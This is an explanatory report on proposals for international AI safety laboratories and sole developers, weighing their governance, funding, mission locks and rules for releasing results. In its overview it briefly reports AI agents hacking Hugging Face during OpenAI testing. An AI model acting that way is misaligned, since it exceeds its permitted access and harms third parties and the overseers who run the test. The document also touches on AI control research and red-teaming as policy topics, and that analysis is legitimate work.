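# International institutions for AI safety research: keeping them committed to safety and releasing their results to commerce

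## What an international AI safety research body would be

An international AI safety research body, or joint safety laboratory, would be an organisation that several governments fund and oversee together, and whose staff do technical research on making advanced AI safe. Researchers and campaigners have proposed versions of this for several years, often comparing them to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. The laboratory's value would depend on how its design keeps it working on safety despite financial, competitive and political pressure to do other work, and on the terms under which companies may use and sell its findings.

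### Frontier models and safety research

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists its technical ingredients as data, algorithms and computing power, and adds the skilled people who supply and combine them. Developers first choose a design for a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable values called weights. In training, thousands of specialised chips run the network over vast amounts of data and adjust the weights. Developers then refine the model, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and more training shifts it towards the answers they prefer. The company then deploys the model, often running many copies at once.

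Most of a model's behaviour comes from this training rather than from code that engineers write. A company can therefore know exactly how it trained a model and still be unable to predict what the model will do in situations the training did not cover. AI safety research tries to predict this behaviour and to prevent harm, including harm from misuse by criminals and hostile states and from models that act against their developers' wishes. AI control research is the part concerned with keeping AI systems under reliable human direction, which includes being able to monitor, correct and stop them.

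The work is far from finished. On 29 November 2026 the director and the research director of the UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests frontier models, wrote to the British prime minister that nobody knows a method for making a model act consistently as its developers intend. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, also quotes their view that "there is no reliable evidence" that present techniques can make more capable systems safe. There have been incidents too. In the summer of 2026 AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. (Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict regulation.)

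### Why developers may pay too little for it

Frontier developers do safety research, and some of it pays for itself because customers want a product that does what they ask. The economic case for public money concerns the rest. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, starts from the textbook definition of a public good. Such a good is non-rivalrous, meaning one party's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can shut others out of it. Examples include a stable climate and the eradication of a disease. A company that spends money on safety bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit, a lower chance of a large accident, goes to its competitors, other countries and people who never buy anything from it. Each actor can also wait for someone else to pay, which economists call free riding.

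Suppose there are ten AI developers, and each gains 30 cents whenever any one of them spends a dollar on safety research. The dollar yields three dollars in total, so the ten would be better off as a group if one of them spent it. But the developer who spends it gets back 30 cents and loses 70, so none of them does. Competition for customers makes the loss worse, because the same dollar could have gone into a faster or cheaper product. An agreement that all ten will pay would solve this in theory, and a joint laboratory is one form it could take.

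The argument doesn't apply to a participant that gains more than a dollar from each dollar it contributes, because it will contribute regardless of what the others do. The economist Mancur Olson called groups with such members "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might be such members in AI safety, although they add that powers acting alone may also speed up a race. They also worry that calling safety everyone's responsibility could take pressure off the few companies and states with the most power over it.

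Lower risk is a public good, but the knowledge that lowers it becomes one only when somebody publishes it. A company can keep a monitoring technique secret or license it to a few partners, which makes the technique a club good, non-rivalrous but excludable. A joint laboratory would face the same choice with every result, so public funding alone would not make its results public goods.

Publishing everything is not an obvious answer either, because some findings are dual-use, meaning they can make AI safer but also more capable or more dangerous. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model more likely to do as people ask, which also makes it a better product. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would let other developers fix the flaw, but would also let an attacker exploit it. Blomquist and colleagues count this overlap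 among the main difficulties, since some safety measures advance capabilities and others need advanced capabilities to work. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) raises the concern that joint research could spread dual-use technology and weaken leading companies' incentive to do safety research themselves. It proposes restricted membership, strong information security and dual appointments, so that company safety researchers could also work at the joint project.

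### Four things called a "CERN for AI"

The phrase "CERN for AI" has no settled meaning. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) attributes the call for one to a single advocate, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted an international collaboration on CERN's scale, with ample money for basic research and results shared with the whole world. His plan aimed at better science and had no special focus on safety. People have since applied the label, or the comparison, to quite different bodies.

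A shared computing facility would give researchers, or whole countries, access to chips they cannot afford alone. Users would choose their own research. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed a similar arrangement, with regional pools of graphics processors.

A safety laboratory would have its own scientists and research programme. An early design is the AI Safety Project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The laboratory would need a lot of computing power and access to companies' models, but the companies would keep building frontier models outside it.

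A sole developer would be the only organisation in the world with permission to build AI above some level of capability. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes one, and *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper with recommendations for the UK AI Safety Summit, calls it a "CERN for AI", although CERN has never had the power to forbid others from doing physics research. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists several proposals with this structure. Some set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training, and others by a judgement of risk.

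An inspectorate would set standards, check whether developers and governments keep to them, and issue warnings when they do not. It would do little research and build no AI models, so it would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, more than CERN.

The safety laboratory and the sole developer are the subject here. Both would own research that companies would pay for, so both would have to decide when to release it.

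### Mission drift and release to commerce

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual shift from its founding purpose to another, such as growth, revenue or national advantage. It can happen without bad faith or any single decision that an outsider could object to. Founders can try to prevent it with a mission lock, a legal or structural device that makes the purpose hard to change.

A release rule sets out who may use or sell a result, when they may do so, and what evidence must first demonstrate that it is safe. If the rule is too loose, the laboratory gives companies dangerous or half-tested technology with public approval. Companies deploy models without useful safety methods that the laboratory has already developed if the rule is too strict.

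An international research body's commitment to safety and its release of results to commerce need to be considered together, because dependence on licence fees can weaken that commitment. In a hypothetical case, twelve governments set up a laboratory and promise it money for five years. In the sixth year two of them leave, and licence fees now have to cover a third of the budget. The laboratory's researchers have a method for catching an AI agent's errors as it works, which also lets the agent run for much longer without supervision. A company offers a large sum for it. The remaining safety tests would take another eighteen months, but the laboratory would run out of money in twelve, so the board decides that the tests so far are enough. After the company pays, the next research plan shifts towards projects that companies might license.

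In this story, the laboratory loosened its release rule because it needed income, and the income from the release then changed its mission. A stricter rule would not have saved the laboratory on its own, because it would still have run out of money. A good statement of purpose in its charter would not have been enough either, since every board member could have believed that keeping the laboratory alive served that purpose.

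### Where matters stand in December 2026

No joint safety laboratory exists. The nearest thing is the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture with more than €1 billion in initial funding, which should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. European countries agreed to set it up to work on frontier models and to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers, rather than to research safety.

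Governments discussed international oversight of AI throughout 2026. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June, about a dozen technology executives had lunch with heads of government, including President Donald Trump. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a coalition under American leadership to shape international rules. Amodei wanted cooperation to include structured access to frontier models and a chip trade that excluded China. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. The lunch produced no binding commitments. Five days earlier, the US government, the proposed leader of the coalition, had acted alone in imposing export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company had disabled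 them worldwide. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to pursue common standards, provided that civil society helped write them and that they were binding, as bank capital rules are.

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. GDN Online noted that the meeting was never intended to produce a treaty. On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to do their work, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross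 capability thresholds. The United States, China and the United Kingdom were not among the 20 countries at launch. The next day Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and the day after that Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, by Aguirre's account.

Company leaders disagreed about whether to slow down. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) notes that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for a slowdown in September, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to continue. American executives also agreed to a voluntary safety code at a meeting with Trump that month. Executives who ask for everyone to slow down are acting much as the public-good argument predicts, though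 they may also have other motives. By 1 December, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI was calling for limits on how powerful superintelligent AI can become, and Anthropic wanted frontier development to keep pace with safety measures.

The first signatories of a declaration made in Paris in November included six governments, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a role for the existing network of national AI safety institutes, and agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, according to the text reproduced in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). This is the beginning of a rule for releasing results, and the hard part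 is deciding which findings are sensitive. Two weeks later, at the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for AI risk within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

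The next opportunity is the G20, which the United Kingdom chairs in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker in September. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" and offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four guardrails as human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. The case for this route is that Britain will set the agenda and already has a capable testing body. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) agrees that the presidency is a chance to lead, but says that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. That condition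 is hard to meet after Trump's speech in September, and the earlier *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) warned that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

Most of these requests are for standards, testing and oversight, which are the work of an inspectorate. Researchers have given the idea of a joint laboratory much more attention than heads of government have.

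### What kinds of evidence there are

Since nobody has run a joint safety laboratory, all the evidence about one is indirect. Written proposals show which problems their designers foresaw, but not whether the designs would work. Formal theory can show what follows from assumptions about incentives, but is only as good as those assumptions. Case histories of earlier international bodies show what happened to real charters and patent rules under pressure, but each case has its own causes and the famous ones may not be typical. Statistics on many organisations and treaties reduce the risk of relying on unusual cases, but they use cruder measures and cover subjects far from AI. The record of today's AI institutes and companies is closest in subject, but it is short, and none of them is a research laboratory that answers to several governments. Tests of whether a developer can show a model to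 be safe before release provide evidence on whether any result could meet a strict release rule, which institutional history cannot settle.

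## Proposals for a shared research laboratory

A safety laboratory would work alongside private developers instead of replacing them. Stanford HAI (2022), a research institute at Stanford University, outlined an early plan for a Multilateral AI Research Institute with its own laboratory at an established university. Later proposals are larger and emphasize safety more. They differ most over who would control the laboratory and who could profit from its results.

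### The AI Safety Project

The AI Safety Project is one of four institutions that Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors outlined in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The others would build scientific consensus, set standards and widen access to AI. The Project would bring together leading researchers and engineers to make advanced systems more reliable and harder to misuse. They would develop tests for dangerous capabilities, training methods that reduce risky behaviour, and procedures for monitoring deployed systems and responding to accidents.

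The Project would have its own engineers and a large amount of computing power, and would obtain models through agreements with leading developers. Ho and his co-authors present it as a way for members to jointly fund a public good, but they give no budget and do not say what would happen if a developer refused access.

CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, are the models for the Project's scale. Both are intergovernmental, but the Project need not be, because much of the expertise is in companies and civil society groups. Governments also disagree about how serious the risks are. Ho and colleagues therefore expected a small group to start it, such as the American and British governments and some AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would widen later so that more countries recognise and use the research. Companies that help found a laboratory are more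 likely to share their models with it, but they would also gain influence over what it studies. The paper contains no rule to limit that influence.

A footnote proposes that the Project publish findings that matter for safety. Members could own other commercially valuable innovations collectively, or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join. This rule works for a finding that clearly belongs in one category, but it does not cover a dual-use result such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

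Access to models is one of the two main risks that Ho and colleagues discuss. A researcher with enough access could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or work out how the developer built it. Companies would resist giving this access for commercial reasons, and a leak could spread dangerous technology. The suggested precautions are restricted membership, information security and limits on what each researcher can see. Some research needs less access. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, can be done just by sending it questions. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, needs the weights, but may not need those of the newest model. Using older models helps only in part, since a method that works on them may fail on a more capable one. Restricted membership also conflicts with the plan to bring in more countries.

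The other risk is that the Project would draw safety researchers away from companies. Safety research may go better next to the people who build the models, and companies need their own specialists. Ho and his co-authors suggest dual appointments or advisory roles. They also expect the Project's prestige and computers to attract people who would otherwise work on something else, so the total number of safety researchers could grow. These replies are reasonable for a small laboratory, but with dual appointments, a researcher on a company's payroll might judge methods that affect the value of that company's products. Ho and his co-authors don't propose the conflict-of-interest rules that the Project would need.

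### The Centre for Future Generations design

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published a much more detailed plan in two reports. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) made the case for a European institution and estimated its cost. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) designed its governance. Both took up a proposal by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, to pool Europe's AI resources as countries had done for CERN.

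This laboratory would do much more than safety research. Its draft mission is to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and to accelerate useful applications, and its designers want it to improve Europe's competitiveness and security from the start. At least 25% of spending on computing and staff would go to foundational research, such as interpretability and reliability, because Petropoulos and colleagues expect resources to shift to quick applications otherwise. This is the plan's clearest mission lock, but it is weak because the laboratory could still spend three-quarters of its resources on larger models, applications and hardware.

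The plan is therefore open to the objection that a safety laboratory would speed up dangerous capabilities. Its designers partly accept this, since they want the laboratory eventually to be able to advance the world's most capable systems responsibly. Juijn and colleagues reply that Europe should fund neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour, rather than try to beat American companies using the same methods as them. If one of these approaches worked, it would be a real contribution, but both companies and the laboratory would then want to scale it up. The objection is weak while the laboratory is far behind the frontier and becomes stronger as it catches up.

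#### Cost

The estimated cost is €30–35 billion over three years. An itemised estimate totals €31.5 billion, including €13 billion for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, €5 billion to connect them, and €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling. A staff of 3,000, at an average of €500,000 a year each, would cost €4.5 billion. Energy and other operations account for the rest. Juijn and colleagues chose the number of chips to compete with leading companies by 2026, so the estimate is already out of date for a laboratory that has yet to open. It also covers only one generation of equipment. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years, so members would have to replace the chips, the largest expense, soon after the first funding period ended, when licence income would be especially tempting.

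#### Fast decisions and oversight

An Executive Director would control daily operations and could appoint and dismiss the directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations. Below them, Programme Directors would run projects lasting five to seven years, with wide freedom to award grants and choose partners. This arrangement is modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives individual managers such freedom so they can pursue risky ideas. New Programme Directors would spend three months refining and defending their plans with a panel of independent experts before the leadership decided whether to go ahead. The panel would continue to review the programme, but only as an adviser.

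A Member Representative Board, with one political representative from each country, would appoint and oversee the director, and could replace them. It would also set the terms of membership and approve major decisions about scaling up or releasing models. Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians for this board because AI is already political, and they feared that a board that looked neutral would invite covert influence. Votes would be partly weighted by how much each country invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, a threshold above one half.

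The designers leave the exact voting weights and threshold to negotiation, but these determine whether one country can block a decision. With a two-thirds threshold, a country with 34% of the votes could stop a release that every other member wanted. If dismissing the director also counted as a major decision, that country could keep a director who had lost the confidence of every other member.

Two expert boards would advise the governments. The Mission Alignment Board, free from management influence, would audit the laboratory's main strategic choices and publish parts of its findings. Its members would propose their own successors, subject to the governments' approval, which would make it harder for one government to fill the board with allies. The board would also draft a plan specifying which extra checks apply once models reach certain capabilities. The Scaling and Deployment Board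 would advise on releases, help write a safety and security framework, and audit whether the laboratory followed it.

This arrangement allows quick decisions, largely because the expert boards have little power to stop them. If the Mission Alignment Board found that the laboratory was drifting from its mission, it could publish its audit, but it could not dismiss the director or veto a release. The governments could do both, but they are also investors who want economic returns, and the plan provides no formal outside oversight of their board. Petropoulos and colleagues have a good reason to keep politicians out of daily decisions, because countries might steer money towards their own industries. However, the design does more to prevent one government from interfering than to prevent the governments from agreeing to change the mission.

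#### Membership and security

The founding members would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, together with trusted partners. The leading candidates for partners are the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and see only lower-security research. Strategic decisions could require a supermajority of the founders as well as of all members. This would keep newcomers from diluting the mission, though the founders could still change their minds about it. Members could also suspend or expel a country that shared technology without permission or obstructed the mission.

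Access would depend on security levels devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Most research would have protection at levels 1 and 2, enough to stop amateurs and most opportunistic professionals. Models above certain risk thresholds, and some cyber defence work, would have level 3 or 4. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by the best-equipped hacking organisations. Juijn and colleagues accept that the laboratory might later need level 5, which is meant for a top-priority operation by one of those organisations with a budget of around $1 billion.

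The leadership would assign each programme to a tier before the research began, so it might have to guess which programmes would produce dual-use results. The framework would tighten security for models that passed capability thresholds, but it has no matching procedure for a research method that turns out to be dangerous halfway through an open programme.

#### What companies would pay and receive

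Data-centre operators and firms that need secure computing, such as pharmaceutical companies, could invest at the start. Other companies could fund a particular programme, or lend it staff or data, in exchange for part of the intellectual property. They could also rent spare computing capacity. Companies would have an advisory role in governance but no executive power. Juijn and colleagues want rigorous screening of co-funders and warn that some may try to sacrifice trustworthiness for speed, but they leave the safeguards to the laboratory's leadership. Companies could keep the profits from products they built on the research, and the laboratory could reinvest its own revenue or share it among its members. If the EU borrowed the money to set up the laboratory, it would have to pay for itself, giving it a strong reason to prefer research that sells.

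The laboratory would restrict the release of its models more tightly as they became more capable. At first, it would publish the weights for anyone to use. When a model was too dangerous for that, it would license the weights to qualified companies in return for programme funding. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and sell access to the running model through its own product team, and the revenue could exceed what its programmes cost. The Scaling and Deployment Board would make recommendations, and the Member Representative Board would approve significant releases.

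Under this rule, the laboratory publishes a model unless there is evidence that it is dangerous. A rule based on demonstrated safety would instead have the laboratory withhold a model until evidence showed it was safe. The danger thresholds do not exist yet, and Petropoulos and colleagues would base them on the voluntary frameworks of AI companies. The rule could also distort the laboratory's incentives, because publishing a model earns no licence fee, licensing one earns something, and selling access to a very dangerous one may earn the most. The plan has no stage that bars everyone outside the laboratory from using a model, however dangerous it is.

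The designers prefer to set up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a public-private partnership under EU law. EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking that manages European supercomputers, began operating ten months after it was proposed, whereas a treaty organisation usually takes years to establish.

### Treaty status and access to company models

An essay by the British think tank Chatham House, written around the time of the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, gives a reason to accept that delay. CERN's founding convention makes it an intergovernmental organisation with privileges and immunities, and governments fund it directly. The essay argues that this insulates CERN from political pressure better than even a national laboratory. Immunity usually protects an international organisation from lawsuits in national courts. It could help a laboratory refuse to hand over a dangerous result, but it could also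 prevent someone harmed by a release from winning compensation, so the treaty would need to provide another way to claim it. A laboratory with treaty status would still face financial pressure, since a government could threaten to leave.

The essay expresses less confidence that the laboratory would get access to models. A laboratory that builds no frontier models would depend on companies for the models, their training data and details of their design. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have promised selected researchers access, but it is unclear how much these promises mean without regulation to back them. Aerospace companies, by contrast, have to share some information to meet safety requirements. Even when AI companies publish their safety concerns, outsiders learn of them late, and good researchers may not want to work for a body that is always behind. If companies cooperated, a joint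 laboratory could compare models from competing firms, which no single company can do.

Chatham House also worries that large technology companies could capture the laboratory, because they have more expertise and money. It recommends CERN's council of member states as a template, arguing that many countries are harder to capture than one. That protection is limited if most of those countries depend on the same few companies for their AI.

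Governments could instead make disclosure compulsory. An American precursor, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, proposes sorting research by risk and applying disclosure rules for medium- and high-risk work to every AI company under US jurisdiction, including those outside the project. This would largely solve the access problem in the United States. The European design would have less leverage over companies, since most of the leading ones are based in the United States and China, and neither country would be a founding member.

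Payment is another way to obtain cooperation. Under the campaign proposal *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, companies that contribute staff and intellectual property would receive a share of revenue and long-term purchase agreements. These terms would give them as much reason to press for early release as to join. The laboratory would also earn money by certifying others' compliance with the rules while selling technology itself.

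### Containment and pooled development

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) is a newer proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It compares an international laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project", a single country's programme to build AI as generally capable as people. The proposed laboratory's operating procedures and decision-making draw on those of Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which study the most dangerous pathogens. The design includes measures against leaks and plans for responding if the development of advanced AI creates a global security threat.

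The comparison is useful because a biology laboratory can publish a vaccine study while keeping the virus inside. An AI laboratory could similarly publish a method for monitoring models while keeping a dangerous model's weights inside. But some dual-use methods are themselves dangerous, and a researcher who leaves the laboratory will still know them. Containment also does not determine who may eventually sell a result.

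In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, one of Ho's co-authors and formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes a more ambitious version in which a growing coalition of companies and countries would pool their work and in time become the leading developer of advanced AI. Companies would have to see a benefit in joining and would keep a role of their own, whereas *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* relies on a global moratorium on other advanced AI development.

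Members would first build chips and data centres to RAND's security level 5, which is higher than any level in the initial European plan. They would then do joint safety research, with competing companies red-teaming one another's models and agreeing on a policy for scaling up safely. Next, they would combine their methods and computing power to build systems well beyond human intelligence, and finally distribute versions of them around the world. Brundage expects these stages to overlap.

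His standard of evidence comes closer than the European one to requiring demonstrated safety. Members would agree on a plan for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They would also consult the public about how much risk to accept. His example is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in exchange for the next level of capability. Members would have to agree on both the acceptable probability and how to estimate it.

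Brundage expects some commercial spin-offs during the security and safety work, because they would help maintain political support. He calls commercialisation a key question but does not specify its terms. This gap is serious because the spin-offs would bring in money before the safety research was finished, and members could come to depend on that money.

He also accepts that combining the members' resources would probably accelerate capabilities. He replies that a project with a large lead could slow down for safety without being overtaken, which closely matched competitors cannot do. This is a good argument if the leading developers join. If several stay out, the project has no large lead and becomes another competitor, with more computing power than its members had separately. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would deal with the most important rivalry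 by having the U.S. and Chinese governments back a single leading laboratory. Brundage himself considers the lack of trust between the two countries a legitimate reason for scepticism.

### Who would make the decisions

The proposals differ in how far they settle four decisions that would matter most when a laboratory came under pressure.

| Proposal | Who can dismiss the director? | Who can stop a project? | Who decides on release? | On what evidence? |
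|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International Institutions for Advanced AI* | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, though safety findings would be public | Not stated |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Member Representative Board | Not stated, but probably the leadership, which approves programmes | Member Representative Board, for significant releases | Danger thresholds in a framework not yet written |
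| Brundage | Left open, though leaders should be replaceable | Left open | Left open, with wider approval for higher-stakes decisions | A joint scaling policy and safety case, within an agreed level of risk |

The Chatham House essay assesses the idea but does not design an institution. It recommends a council of member states and otherwise leaves the four questions unanswered.

None of the designs in the table clearly gives an independent body the power to stop a project. A project could easily drift from a safety purpose to a commercial one over several years without producing any release for governments to vote on. The European design could address this by letting the Mission Alignment Board suspend a programme until the governments had voted on it. This would delay some good research, but the governments would have to approve any change of purpose openly.

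Brundage raises the opposite danger, that a country or company with a secret AI project might use its vote to hold the laboratory back while its own project caught up. He suggests that randomly selected people, with no stake in any competitor, might make some of the decisions. This could work for questions about acceptable risk, but the people selected would need independent technical advice to judge a safety case.

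### Whether an inspectorate should come first

Chatham House warns that a laboratory that concentrates on technical fixes could distract governments from regulation and accountability. The laboratory would have no power over a company that ignored its findings, and governments that had paid billions for it might feel they had done enough. A research laboratory alone would also not provide the mandatory testing and verification in the leaders' call published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) instead propose that countries extend a system of standards, licensing and liability for civilian AI to the global level.

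The contrary view is that rules should follow research. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* proposes a cycle that starts with reliable, timely research on risks, which then informs regulation. Inspectors need something to measure, and the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute warned in November that the science is still far from ready. A treaty with inspections could also take a long time. Ho and colleagues point out that international standard-setting tends to be slow and that countries have often failed to agree on verification, as with the Biological Weapons Convention.

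Several proponents support both kinds of institution. Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie co-wrote both the paper that describes the AI Safety Project and the paper on global licensing. Duncan Cass-Beggs, the lead author of the high-containment proposal, also worked with Clare and colleagues on *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which presents a treaty framework as a way to accelerate international cooperation.

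Frazier's argument is convincing for rules that require a developer to prove a model safe, because nobody can write a good test without the research. It is much weaker for rules that need no new science. Inspectors could already check whether a company had reported an incident, let in outside evaluators or disclosed a large training run, so governments have no reason to wait for a laboratory's results before adopting such rules. They also have no reason to postpone the research until they agree on a treaty. However, they should establish a legal right to examine frontier models before spending tens of billions of euros on a laboratory. Without that right, its researchers would depend on the goodwill of the companies they were assessing, and a company could withdraw access after the first unwelcome finding.

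## Proposals for a single international developer of advanced AI

A sole developer would not need companies' permission to examine frontier models, because it would build them itself and governments would stop others from doing so. Its rules on what to release would also matter much more than a safety laboratory's. Companies can go on selling their existing models if a safety laboratory withholds a method, but nobody could legally sell anything as capable as a model that a sole developer withheld. If the sole developer released a dangerous model, customers could not switch to a more careful supplier.

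### MAGIC

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis published *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* in October 2023. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They proposed a treaty that would create one very secure facility and prohibit everyone else from training AI with more than a set amount of computing power.

Cloud companies, which rent computing power to almost all AI developers, would have to refuse any training run above the limit. They already track the size of their customers' jobs, so Hausenloy and his co-authors expect that countries would need no new monitoring at home. Members would later keep a directory of advanced chips, and would refuse to export chips or the equipment for making them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed limit would allow more capable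 models every year. Hausenloy and his co-authors therefore propose lowering the limit over time. That would gradually bring smaller companies and universities under the ban and give them reason to lobby against it.

Inside the facility, researchers would start with models of about GPT-4's ability, which was the frontier in 2023. They would look for designs that people can interpret and whose abilities have known limits, and try to build a provably safe model that matches existing ones. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models. If not, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. Researchers would therefore have to demonstrate safety before further development as well as before release, a much stricter requirement than the European plan's. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet that such designs will work.

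Security would be extreme, with the most sensitive systems cut off from outside networks. Scientists would go through background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for disclosing secrets. Non-compete clauses would bar them from similar work after they left, to keep them from using what they remembered. Many good researchers would refuse such terms. The paper also acknowledges that one secretive centre may make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and suggests a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a compromise.

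MAGIC's first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. After checking that a tool posed no safety risk, MAGIC would give it to every member, since an extra copy costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems would come later, if researchers could control them, and members would share the profits. This order is sensible because the early releases would be relatively easy to test and would not make MAGIC dependent on sales.

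The paper also gives an example of a dual-use result. Suppose MAGIC's researchers, trying to rely less on networks that nobody understands, found a way to get the same ability from a much smaller network. A company could apply the method to the largest existing network and get a far more capable model. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want thorough vetting before MAGIC shares research, even with scientists from member countries.

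The MAGIC proposal sets aside the politics of a moratorium and the laws that would enforce it. It does not specify voting rules, who would check the products, or the terms on which a company could license one. A general-purpose model can never literally meet a standard of "no safety risks", so MAGIC would need something like Brundage's agreed level of risk.

### The Forethought draft treaty

The philosopher William MacAskill filled many of these gaps in January 2026. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, includes his plain-English draft of a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, and wrote them down so that others could criticise them.

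The treaty would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the manufacture of advanced chips. The organisation would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts.

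Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 computing operations unless the organisation approved and could verify that the training did not enable the model to automate AI research to a meaningful extent. The monopoly would therefore be incomplete, since a company could get permission to train a large model that lacked this ability. Automated AI research matters most because it could produce more capable successors very quickly. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists an automated AI researcher under the first of the company's three main goals. OpenAI would have to give up building one or do so as the organisation's contractor.

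Non-member countries that respected the threshold and did not attack members would be "in good standing". They would receive some of the profits, access to certain models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

#### What counts as safe, and who owns the results

MacAskill calls a model "safe" if developers have tested it extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and if it cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans, such as making a new biological weapon. He calls it "secure" if nobody could steal it, even with a state-level cyberattack, and nobody could realistically make it unsafe by altering it.

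The condition about control describes an effort rather than a result, so a developer could test a model for a year, find a considerable risk that it could not remove, and still say that it had minimised the risk. The definition of security is more demanding. Publishing the weights of a very capable model would usually fail to meet it, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. But the definitions are in the preamble, and the draft does not require a model to meet them before release. Members would vote on releases and on a responsible scaling policy, which sets the safeguards a developer needs at each level of capability.

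The organisation would own all the intellectual property, including the models, so its contractors could not sell them without permission. It could bring results to market by deploying a model, releasing the weights, or passing its rights to one or more companies to commercialise. Each of these would be a "major decision" that needs two-thirds of the votes. So would choosing the contractor, limiting what values the AI may have (for instance, it should not be loyal to one country or person), excluding a willing member, judging whether a country is in good standing, enforcing the agreements and amending the treaty.

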